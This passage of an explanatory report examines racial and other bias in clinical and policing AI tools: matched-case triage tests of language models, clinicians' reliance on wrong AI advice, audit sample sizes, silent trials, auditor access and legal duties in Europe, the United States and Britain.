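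In most cases, race made no difference to the triage level. The table counts the pairs whose two triage levels differed, totaled across the four arrangements, out of about 1,440 pairs per model. The first two columns of figures use the median of the five copies' answers before any discussion.

| Model | Before discussion: Black version more urgent | Before discussion: White version more urgent | Team decision: Black version more urgent | Team decision: White version more urgent |
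|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 80 | 25 | 97 | 25 |
| Mistral | 127 | 26 | 107 | 47 |
| MedGemma | 93 | 24 | 92 | 24 |
| Phi-4 | 63 | 26 | 72 | 25 |
| Llama | 99 | 11 | 70 | 0 |

The teams gave both versions the same level about 92% of the time. Their average gaps ranged from 0.02 to 0.07 of a triage level, and a gap of 0.05 is equivalent to moving one patient in 20 up one level. The 60 runs aren't independent tests, because they all used the same 120 cases. But the gap was in the same direction for all five models, and most teams also rated the Hispanic and Asian versions more urgent than the White one, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

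The evidence is much weaker for Wang and colleagues' further conclusion that every model has at least one arrangement that amplifies its bias. The average gap across the 20 teams was 0.044 of a level both before and after the discussion. Mistral's initial gap ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 between arrangements, even though the arrangement can't affect the initial answers, so random variation was about as large as the supposed effects of the arrangements. The study shows that discussion did not remove the bias, but it does not show that discussion reliably made the bias worse.

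One case shows how discussion can hide a disagreement. A 47-year-old man with a history of sudden cardiac arrest has a fever two days after a medical procedure. In one run, all five copies of Qwen3 rated the White version of the case level 3. For the Black version, three copies chose level 2 and two chose level 3. After one round of discussion, those two switched to level 2, so the final record showed unanimous ratings for each version.

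An auditor who compared only average accuracy could miss the gap. In the 60 cases with a recorded triage level, the teams were off by an average of 0.7 to 1.0 levels, and this error differed by at most 0.044 levels between the Black and White versions. Testing each model alone on matched cases would have revealed the racial bias, but not its size in a team.

Sex bias may be an example of a problem that appears only in a team. Working alone, Qwen3 showed no sex gap in its scan recommendations. During the discussion in one team arrangement, the gap changed in ten cases, each time in favour of the male version. The team's final decisions again showed no gap, so there is no sign that patients would have been affected. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

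Several apparent remedies failed. Telling the model in the final step to ignore race, or removing race from the case note it read in that step, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02, because the five earlier answers already reflected the bias. Warning every copy about stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 teams. Asking two of the models to explain their answers didn't help either, because none of the 1,983 explanations for differing decisions mentioned race.

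Removing race from the note before any copy read it eliminated the gap by making the two versions identical, and it barely changed accuracy. The researchers prefer to give each copy a different version of the patient. When every copy could read all the others' answers, this reduced the disagreement between the copies that saw the Black and White versions by 67% to 94%. Removing race was simpler and worked at least as well in this experiment. Their method might be useful for real records, where proxy variables would remain after race was removed, but the study didn't test it on them.

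### What a difference between answers means

A consistent difference between matched versions shows that the changed word affected the answer, but it doesn't show which answer was right. In the fever case, the team may have rated the White patient dangerously low or the Black patient needlessly high. Finding out which requires evidence about what the patient needed.

The models generally rated patients as less urgent than the hospital had recorded, so rating the Black version of a case as more urgent tended to bring it closer to the record. In four of the five models, the average error was slightly smaller for the Black version. The more dangerous mistakes may therefore have been those that would have left White patients waiting too long. But a recorded triage level is a judgement made when the patient arrived, not a medical outcome, and it may have its own label bias. Wang and colleagues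 argue that the gap is harmful in either direction because care should depend on a patient's needs, and urgent places are limited.

Some differences in care are medically justified. A doctor should consider pregnancy when a 30-year-old woman has abdominal pain, but not when a man has it. A homeless patient may need a hospital bed for a wound that someone else could look after at home. It is much harder to think of a medical reason why income should determine whether a patient needs a scan.

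One way to avoid the problem is to use questions whose right answer is known and doesn't depend on the detail being changed. Ahmed and Sadka created 4,659 such items from American medical licensing questions by changing the patient's sex, race or age while keeping the correct answer the same. If a model changes its answer, at least one of the two answers must be wrong. But this design leaves out cases where a patient's background should matter, so a model that ignored sex completely could do well on it.

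Finding no difference between the two versions of a note doesn't show that a model is safe for both groups, because the model could miss the same illness in both. The experiment also changes only one word in the note, so it can't reveal the effect of test results that may be missing from real notes because staff test some groups less often than others.

### Short case notes and full records

The fever note is only about 50 words long, while a real record can contain years of visits, test results and notes by many people. The gap could be smaller on full records than on short notes, because a single word about race might matter less. It could also be larger, because names, languages, addresses and insurance details could reveal the patient's background in many places.

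Accuracy on short notes may not carry over to real care either. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues point out in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* that medical licensing exams don't test many of the skills that real clinical decisions require. The writer of a short note has already done part of the clinical work by selecting the relevant facts. Matched short notes are a good way to detect that a model responds to a patient's background, but they give poor estimates of how many real patients would get different care.

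Results can also become outdated when a model changes. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023 GPT-4 consistently advised sending a patient with chest symptoms to the emergency department. By May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days for the same case.

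### Physicians who saw the same case with different actors

Goh and colleagues designed that trial mainly to test people. They showed 50 American physicians a video of a patient describing chest symptoms. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, both reading the same script. The physicians answered four questions, then received GPT-4's advice and could change their answers.

With GPT-4's advice, the physicians' accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. Both groups improved by about 18 percentage points, so there was no sign that physicians used the advice less for one patient than for the other. But with only 25 physicians in each group and a single case, the trial could easily have missed a modest difference. The patients also differed in race, sex and actor, so the initial gap can't be attributed to any one of these. Because the prepared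 advice was the same for both patients, the trial couldn't show the effect of biased advice.

### Clinicians who receive biased or wrong advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) reports a trial that tested biased AI advice directly on 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians saw short descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

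Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the X-ray a model relied on. With the biased models, the heatmap highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 73.0% | |
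| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reports that the loss came mainly from lower specificity, as clinicians accepted diagnoses the patients didn't have. The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of it (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), a difference that could be due to chance. A modest benefit is still possible, but even a 7.2-point gain would not make up for the whole loss.

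Biased advice lowered accuracy about four times as much as good advice raised it. On these figures, a tool without heatmaps would lower average accuracy if more than about one in five of its predictions were biased in this way. If the bias affected only one patient in ten, average accuracy would rise by about 1.5 percentage points, and a hospital that measured only the average would conclude that the tool had helped, even though accuracy for the affected patients had fallen by 11 points.

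Experience partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

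Training physicians to use AI doesn't fully protect them from its errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI answers critically. They diagnosed six written cases with optional access to ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. If the whole difference came from those three cases, scores on them were about 23 points lower.

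The average effect in such experiments depends heavily on how often the researchers make the advice wrong. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* used images of eardrums and invented AI advice that was right for 18 images and wrong for three. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. In the Pakistani trial, half of one group's cases contained errors. Neither experiment's average effect predicts the effect of a real tool with a different error rate. How often people follow the advice when it is wrong is a more useful figure.

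### Explanations, citations and warnings

Written explanations might work better than heatmaps, because a doctor can check each step. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested written explanations on 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked without AI. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis without reasoning were 5.0 points more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance.

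Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot errors, but their other results give this little support. GPT-4's diagnoses were more often right when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%). When they were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time without it. Radiologists did worse with a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, choosing the first answer in 63% to 80% of cases where it was wrong. The step-by-step format therefore seems to have helped at least partly because the diagnoses were more accurate.

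Citations can also mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong.

Physicians more often gave up a correct answer when they thought a citation supported the AI's wrong one. They kept their correct answer in 8 of 23 such decisions, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. These numbers are small, and the citations were not assigned at random. Physicians who were already unsure may have been more willing to see support in a source.

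A direct warning looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's score on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

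Three other language models produced the ratings, which limits what this result shows about bias. Other models may easily detect an error that a researcher has inserted, but they are less likely to detect a bias they share. In the triage study, the results of all five models skewed in the same direction.

### How far a human reviewer can catch errors

Clinicians catch some of a model's errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists supervised a model called AMIE. They found clinically significant invented statements in 6.5% of its answers. They usually spotted such statements, and the cardiologists and AMIE together made fewer errors overall. A doctor can catch many of these mistakes by checking the patient's file, such as when the model describes a feature that the heart scan report didn't mention.

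However, having a clinician review a model's advice does not reliably combine the strengths of both, since the clinician can reject good advice as well as accept bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials from 2024 to 2026 in which physicians using a language model did not clearly outperform the model alone.

The biases found in matched-case tests are especially hard for a reviewer to catch because a nurse sees only one version of each patient. Level 2 and level 3 may both look reasonable for a man with a fever after a procedure, and nothing in the case shows that the model would have chosen differently if he had been of another race. A reviewer could check every decision carefully and still miss the bias. Finding it requires comparing many decisions, either between groups or between matched versions of the same case.

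These experiments tested clinicians, mostly on written cases or images with no patient waiting, and sometimes the tool made far more errors than a real one would. Their percentages don't transfer to detectives checking a face match or judges reading a risk score. The wrongful arrests after face searches show that police also accept wrong answers, but not how often. Laws that require human oversight are better justified if the reviewer has independent evidence to check, such as an alibi or a blood test, and enough time to check it.

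## What an audit before deployment can and cannot catch

An audit before deployment is a planned check of a tool while the organisation can still change it or decide not to use it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes how an organisation can audit its own systems in five stages. The auditors establish what the tool is for, map the people and parts involved, collect the documents, test the tool, and agree with its developers on what to change. Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, illustrate this with two invented clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile, and its audit might lead to a new version trained on more varied faces. The other wants to screen families for child abuse. The audit may end that project, because a false alarm could break up a family and a missed case could result in a child's death.

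Newer checklists for hospitals add tests on local patients. For a police or hospital tool, the combined procedure looks like this:

1. State the decision and the true outcome. The team writes down who will see the score, what they will do with it and what they need to know, such as which patients need extra care.
2. Question the label. The team asks the seller which recorded quantity the model predicts, and compares it with another measure of the true outcome, as the audit of the care-management score compared costs with chronic conditions.
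3. Examine the data. The team counts the people in each group, checks whether doctors test (or police stop) some groups more often, and looks for inputs that reveal a clinic, a camera or a person's race.
4. Test errors by group, at the threshold staff will use.
5. Validate locally, on recent records from the hospital or police force that will use the tool. The team also tests a simple alternative, such as a map of last year's crimes.
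6. Run a silent trial on live cases.
7. Set stopping rules, which say what results would prevent or end the tool's use. The team should agree on them before it sees any test results.
8. Plan monitoring, including who will repeat the checks and who can switch the tool off.

Because no team can test everything, Raji and colleagues borrow failure modes and effects analysis from aerospace and medical devices. The team lists what could go wrong, ranks each failure by how likely and how harmful it is, and uses the ranking to decide which tests get the most effort. Raji and colleagues also advise against yes-or-no questions, which turn a checklist into a box-ticking exercise. For example, a team has to think harder to answer "Which patients who need care would this label miss?" than "Did you check the label for bias?"

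Checking what the label measures takes less work than the other steps. Anyone who had asked what the care-management score predicted would have learned that it was spending, whereas measuring the harm took the records of almost 50,000 patients. The framework from Raji and colleagues is weak on this point because its list of documents covers how the developers collected the data but doesn't include a comparison of the label with the true outcome.

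### How many cases a subgroup audit needs

Sensitivity is measured only on people who have the outcome, so an audit of thousands of patients may rest on a few dozen cases. To compare sensitivities p₁ and p₂ in two groups of equal size, the number of real cases needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no gap. The 0.84 gives the audit 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a gap that exists. For sepsis, about 3.3% of the encounters that Wong and colleagues studied were cases, which gives these numbers:

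| Sensitivity in the two groups | Cases needed per group | Encounters needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 95 | 2,900 |
| 60% and 50% | 385 | 11,700 |
| 60% and 55% | 1,530 | 46,400 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many cases. Adding patients from the larger group, White patients, helps only up to a point. Even with an unlimited number of them, an auditor would need almost 200 cases in the smaller group to detect a fall from 60% to 50%.

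The University of Michigan's hospital recorded 1,078 sepsis cases among White patients in the four months of the study, but only 32 among Asian patients. If the alert caught 60% of the White cases and had a true sensitivity of 50% for Asian patients, an audit of these cases would have about a 20% chance of detecting the gap. The hospital would need about two years of records, at the same rate of cases, to raise that chance to 80%. All four health systems together had 198 Asian and 4,782 White cases, which would give an audit a 79% chance of detecting the gap if it were the same everywhere. Hospitals could pool their results by exchanging counts, without sharing patient records.

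False alarms are much easier to audit than missed cases because most patients don't have sepsis. Michigan had 1,097 encounters with Asian patients without sepsis. If the false positive rate were 17% for White patients and 22% for Asian patients, an audit would have a more than 95% chance of detecting the difference. A hospital can therefore have good evidence that its false alarms are evenly spread across racial groups but almost none about its missed cases, which are usually more dangerous.

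"No significant difference" is a poor summary of a small audit. If the tool caught 16 of the 32 Asian cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Auditors do better to set the largest acceptable gap in advance and pass the tool only if the confidence interval for the gap excludes it. With 385 cases in each group and a sensitivity of 60% in both, that interval would extend about seven percentage points either side of the estimate, so the audit could usually rule out a ten-point gap but not a five-point one.

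### Missing race data and overlapping groups

An auditor can't compare racial groups without knowing patients' race. Race was unknown in 2% of encounters at Michigan and 8% at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where 124 sepsis cases had no recorded race and only 30 were recorded as Asian. If a quarter of those 124 were Asian patients, the true number of Asian cases would be about twice the recorded one. The sepsis rate among patients of unknown race was above average at Michigan and below average in the other three systems, so an auditor can't assume that these patients resemble the rest. The study also put American Indian, Middle Eastern, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients into one "other" category, which can hide a problem in any of these groups.

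Some auditors guess race from names and addresses, and wrong guesses make a gap between groups look smaller. If 20% of the people assigned to each of two groups belong to the other, a true difference between 60% and 50% would appear as 58% and 52%. The audit would then need about 1,075 cases in each group to detect it, instead of 385. Asking people directly is more accurate, but privacy law can restrict what organisations may do with the answers. The European Union eased this problem in July 2026 with an amendment to the AI Act that, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

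An audit that compares groups by one characteristic at a time can miss disparities between groups defined by a combination of characteristics. Suppose a tool catches 80% of cases among Black men and White women, but 40% among Black women and White men, with equal numbers of cases in all four groups. It catches 60% of cases for each race and for each sex, so separate audits by race and by sex would show no disparity.

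Dividing the patients further, by five racial categories, two sexes and three age bands, makes 30 groups, and some will have almost no cases. If the auditor also ran 30 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 79%. A standard correction raises the number of cases needed to detect a ten-point gap from 385 per group to about 780. A sensible compromise is to choose a few combinations in advance, based on which failures would be most harmful, and to publish the results for the rest, with confidence intervals, as leads for later study.

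### What silent trials find

A silent trial can reveal faults that a test on old records misses. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model in Toronto that reads ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys and predicts which kidneys are obstructed and will need surgery. On images held back from its original dataset, the model had an AUROC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%. From August to December 2020, the researchers ran it on new patients without telling the doctors what it predicted, and the AUROC fell to 0.50. The model flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100%, and an audit that measured only sensitivity would have missed the failure.

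The team first suspected a difference in the patients, who were younger than those in the original data and had a different mix of left and right kidneys affected. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, because the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before running the model, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. They then retrained the model with the new patients included and ran a second silent trial, in which the AUROC was 0.91 or 0.92, depending on the version. Comparing patients by race, sex or age would not have found this fault.

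The subgroup results are less convincing. Kwong and colleagues report a sensitivity above 90% in every subgroup with any cases and take this as support for the model's safety. But only six of the 75 scans of obstructed kidneys in the second trial came from girls. The model caught all six, and the paper gives a confidence interval of 100% to 100%, apparently because the researchers calculated it by resampling those six correct results. A standard exact calculation gives 54% to 100%. The researchers compared patients by postal district but not by race.

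The trial also did not test whether the label was accurate. A kidney counted as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery, so the model was learning to predict surgeons' decisions. If surgeons operated too rarely on one group, the model's predictions would still have counted as correct in the silent trial whenever they matched those decisions.

Hospitals can't always run a silent trial. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions of the Epic sepsis model silently, but the hospitals already relied on the alerts for patient care. Testing a tool before anyone depends on it avoids this problem.

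*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals oversee AI, also finds that methods for running silent trials vary and no standard exists. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, argue for more local testing because hospitals often lack evidence on how a tool performs on their own patients. Even a well-run silent trial measures only the tool's predictions. Showing that patients benefit requires a trial in which staff act on the output, and *AI as an intervention* points out that randomised trials of this kind are expensive.

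### Stopping rules and monitoring

An audit changes little if nobody has agreed on what to do about a bad result. British police chiefs might have found it harder to abandon their stricter face-search threshold if they had agreed on a rule before the test and made someone outside the police responsible for enforcing it.

A hospital might decide not to launch a sepsis alert if it catches fewer than 55% of cases overall, or if the share it catches differs by more than ten points between any two large groups. The rule must also cover results that are too uncertain to pass or fail, as they would be for Michigan's 32 Asian cases. The hospital could then extend the trial, pool its counts with other hospitals, or launch the alert on condition that it keeps counting. Choosing ten points is a value judgement. Raji and colleagues note that safety engineers usually define how much risk is tolerable,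 but that auditors of AI have no accepted standard for how close to equal is close enough.

After launch, the hospital has to repeat the checks because patients, equipment and software change. It can detect a fall in overall sensitivity quickly. Michigan recorded 1,345 sepsis cases in four months. At that rate, it would take about five weeks to collect 385 cases, enough to detect a fall from 60% to 50% by comparison with an earlier five-week period. A fall that affected only Asian patients could go unnoticed for years. Staff may notice a problem before it shows up in the statistics. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a review of published advice to hospitals, recommends clear channels for reporting errors. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many proposals for monitoring and retiring models, but little direct evidence of how hospitals do either.

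### Outputs, data or the model itself

The problems an auditor can find also depend on the access the developer gives them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main kinds. Black-box access lets the auditor give the system inputs and see its outputs. White-box access lets them examine and modify the model itself. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, the documentation and the results of the developer's own tests.

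| Access | What it allows | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Matched-case tests, and subgroup audits if the auditor has separate records of outcomes | The label, and usually the cause of a gap |
| Data and documents | Checks of the label, missing tests and under-represented groups | Whether the trained model relies on a suspicious input |
| The model itself | Measuring what drives a score, and searching for race in the model's internal calculations | Whether the label measures the true outcome |

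*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should insist on at least having access to a system's outputs. This access provides evidence about the actual system, works for any kind of model and is less likely to leak trade secrets. Outputs were enough to find the racial gaps in British face searches and in the teams of language models that rated emergency cases.

Casper and colleagues object that an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and that a developer who knows the test can adjust the model to pass it without fixing the underlying fault. Their example is about political bias, but it applies equally well to race. Testing many cases can't prove that a model never uses a patient's race. But if no classifier can recover race from the model's internal calculations, the model is much less likely to be using it, although recovering race would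 not prove that the model uses it.

Their paper is mainly about large language models, for which hidden abilities are a major concern. For risk scores trained on police or hospital records, an auditor can probably learn more from the data and documents than from the model itself. An auditor who had every number inside the care-management model but didn't know what it predicted could have explained each score in detail and still missed that spending was the wrong target.

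Developers often cite trade secrets to refuse access. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tests remotely on the developer's computers or work in a secure room on its premises, under confidentiality agreements like those financial auditors sign. Internal auditors already have full access, but they work for the organisation whose product they audit. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this conflict of interest and see internal audits as only one part of a wider system of checks.

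### Which faults each method can find

In the table, "partly" means that the method needs extra data to find the fault, or shows that something is wrong without showing why.

| Method | Label bias | Proxy variable | Selective labels | Distribution shift | Feedback loop | Misuse by staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of labels | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Audit of the training data | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
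| Subgroup audit on old records | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Matched-case test | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Local validation | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| Silent trial | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| Simulation | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Experiment with staff | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Monitoring after launch | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |

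Subgroup audits, local validation and silent trials normally all use the same recorded label. If that label misrepresents the true outcome, a tool can pass all three and still be wrong, so the three results are not independent evidence. A hospital can collect better outcome data during the silent trial, for example by testing a random sample of patients whom no doctor chose to test. The trial could then also detect label bias and selective labels.

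A silent trial can't detect a feedback loop because nobody acts on the output. A simulation can show whether a loop is possible, but it can't reliably predict how strong the loop will be. The best evidence comes after launch, if the organisation records which cases it found because of the tool. For instance, a police force could mark every incident that officers discovered while patrolling an area the tool had flagged.

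Misuse is hard to test for in advance because people use systems in ways the designers did not intend, as Chicago's police did when they chose raid targets from a list meant partly to protect people. An experiment can measure how often doctors accept wrong advice, but it cannot predict what a department will do with a score two years later. Access logs and random checks of individual decisions are more useful for detecting misuse once a system is in use.

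### Legal duties in Europe, the United States and Britain

The EU's AI Act has the broadest requirements, but most of those that matter here don't apply yet. The law classes several police uses as high-risk, including tools that help assess a person's risk of offending, and does the same for systems that sort emergency patients by urgency. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. Public bodies must generally assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment in force since July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices, they start in 2028.

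Developers often carry out the required assessment themselves. The law also leaves out some of the tools researchers have studied most. Its high-risk list includes forecasts of where crime will happen only if they profile individuals.

Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. A list that ranked residents only by age, contacts and neighbourhood would probably be illegal. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime, so detectives could probably use one to assess a suspect already linked to a burglary by fingerprints. The ban's reach will depend heavily on how courts interpret "solely", because police can usually point to some other information they considered.

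American hospitals have a narrower duty. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and a rule in the Federal Register (2024) applies this to tools that support decisions about patient care. By May 1, 2025, hospitals had to make reasonable efforts to identify such tools and reduce the risk of discrimination. The American College of Radiology reported that staff changes and the removal of official guidance had left the government's enforcement plans unclear. In October 2025, a court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest remain in force.

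The duty to identify tools applies to tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or another protected characteristic. The care-management score did not use race, and neither did most of the clinical algorithms in the US government's review. A hospital that looked only for tools with race as an input would miss many of the tools that most need an audit, although the general ban on discrimination still covers those tools.

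Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required makers of certified health-record software to give hospitals information about the predictive models they supply, including tests of fairness. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing this requirement. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) considers what hospital leaders can do as federal requirements narrow, and offers sample contract clauses and a checklist to use before buying a tool. Contracts can secure much of the same information, but a small hospital has little bargaining power with a large seller. Runquist therefore proposes a separate, tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients.

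British public bodies have a general duty to consider how their decisions affect equality. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its live face recognition software was biased by race or sex. The ruling means a police force can't simply rely on the seller's assurance, but the court didn't specify how large a test must be or what gap between groups is acceptable.

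The National Health Service requires organisations that introduce new software to document its clinical risks. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how one site met this requirement. Staff first ran the AI tool in "shadow mode", with its output hidden from radiologists, and used the results to choose its settings and prepare the safety documents.

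### What hospitals check in practice

Most of what researchers know about auditing in practice comes from surveys of American hospitals. In the 2023 survey, 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked them for accuracy using their own data, and 44% had checked them for bias (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). Wealthier hospitals were more likely to check. Poorer hospitals also differ most from the academic centres where many models originate, so their patients may be at greater risk from an unsuitable model.

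Checks became more common the following year. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, report these shares of hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models:

| Check | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Bias | 45.0% | 56.9% |
| Monitoring after launch | Not asked | 58.1% |

The 2024 figure for bias is 74% if it includes hospitals that had checked only a few of their models. These figures probably overstate how well hospitals check their models, because they are self-reported and a yes could mean anything from a full audit to a single comparison of AUROCs. About one hospital in five did not know whether it had checked for bias. Huang and colleagues also found that 16.8% of hospitals were unsure who had developed their models, up from 1.0% a year earlier. These hospitals can't ask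 the developer what label a model predicts.

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share in 2024. They warn that such rapid adoption makes effective governance harder. Many uses of generative AI, such as drafting notes, produce no single score to compare with an outcome, so hospitals will need other audit methods, including matched-case tests.

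There seems to be no comparable survey of police forces. Journalists, inspectors and researchers did most of the known audits of police tools, often years after officers started using the tools.

### Costs and false assurance

An audit takes staff time and delays a tool that may help people. If a sepsis alert would prevent one death a month, waiting two years to collect enough Asian cases at a hospital like Michigan's would lead to 24 deaths that the alert could have prevented. A ten-point gap in sensitivity there would mean about ten more missed cases a year among Asian patients, not all of them fatal. The better choice would be to launch the alert, keep counting missed cases and pool the results with other hospitals. For a tool that leads to arrests or detention, it is more reasonable to wait until the evidence is good enough, because the people it wrongly flags are harmed and get no benefit.

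A weak audit can be worse than none if staff trust the tool more because it passed. With 32 cases in the smaller group, an audit would miss a ten-point gap four times out of five, and the hospital could truthfully report that it had found no significant difference. Raji and colleagues warn that organisations can come to use audits to manage their reputations. One safeguard is to publish, next to each result, the number of cases and the smallest gap the audit could reliably have detected.

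A good audit can still be worth the time and money. The Toronto trial took five months and prevented doctors from receiving a model that would have flagged every infant's kidneys. Finding out what a model predicts may take only a few emails to the seller, and it can expose a fault that no later test against the same records would reveal. An organisation with little money should start there, then test the tool on its own recent records, and save the more expensive work for tools whose errors could lead to someone's death or loss of liberty.
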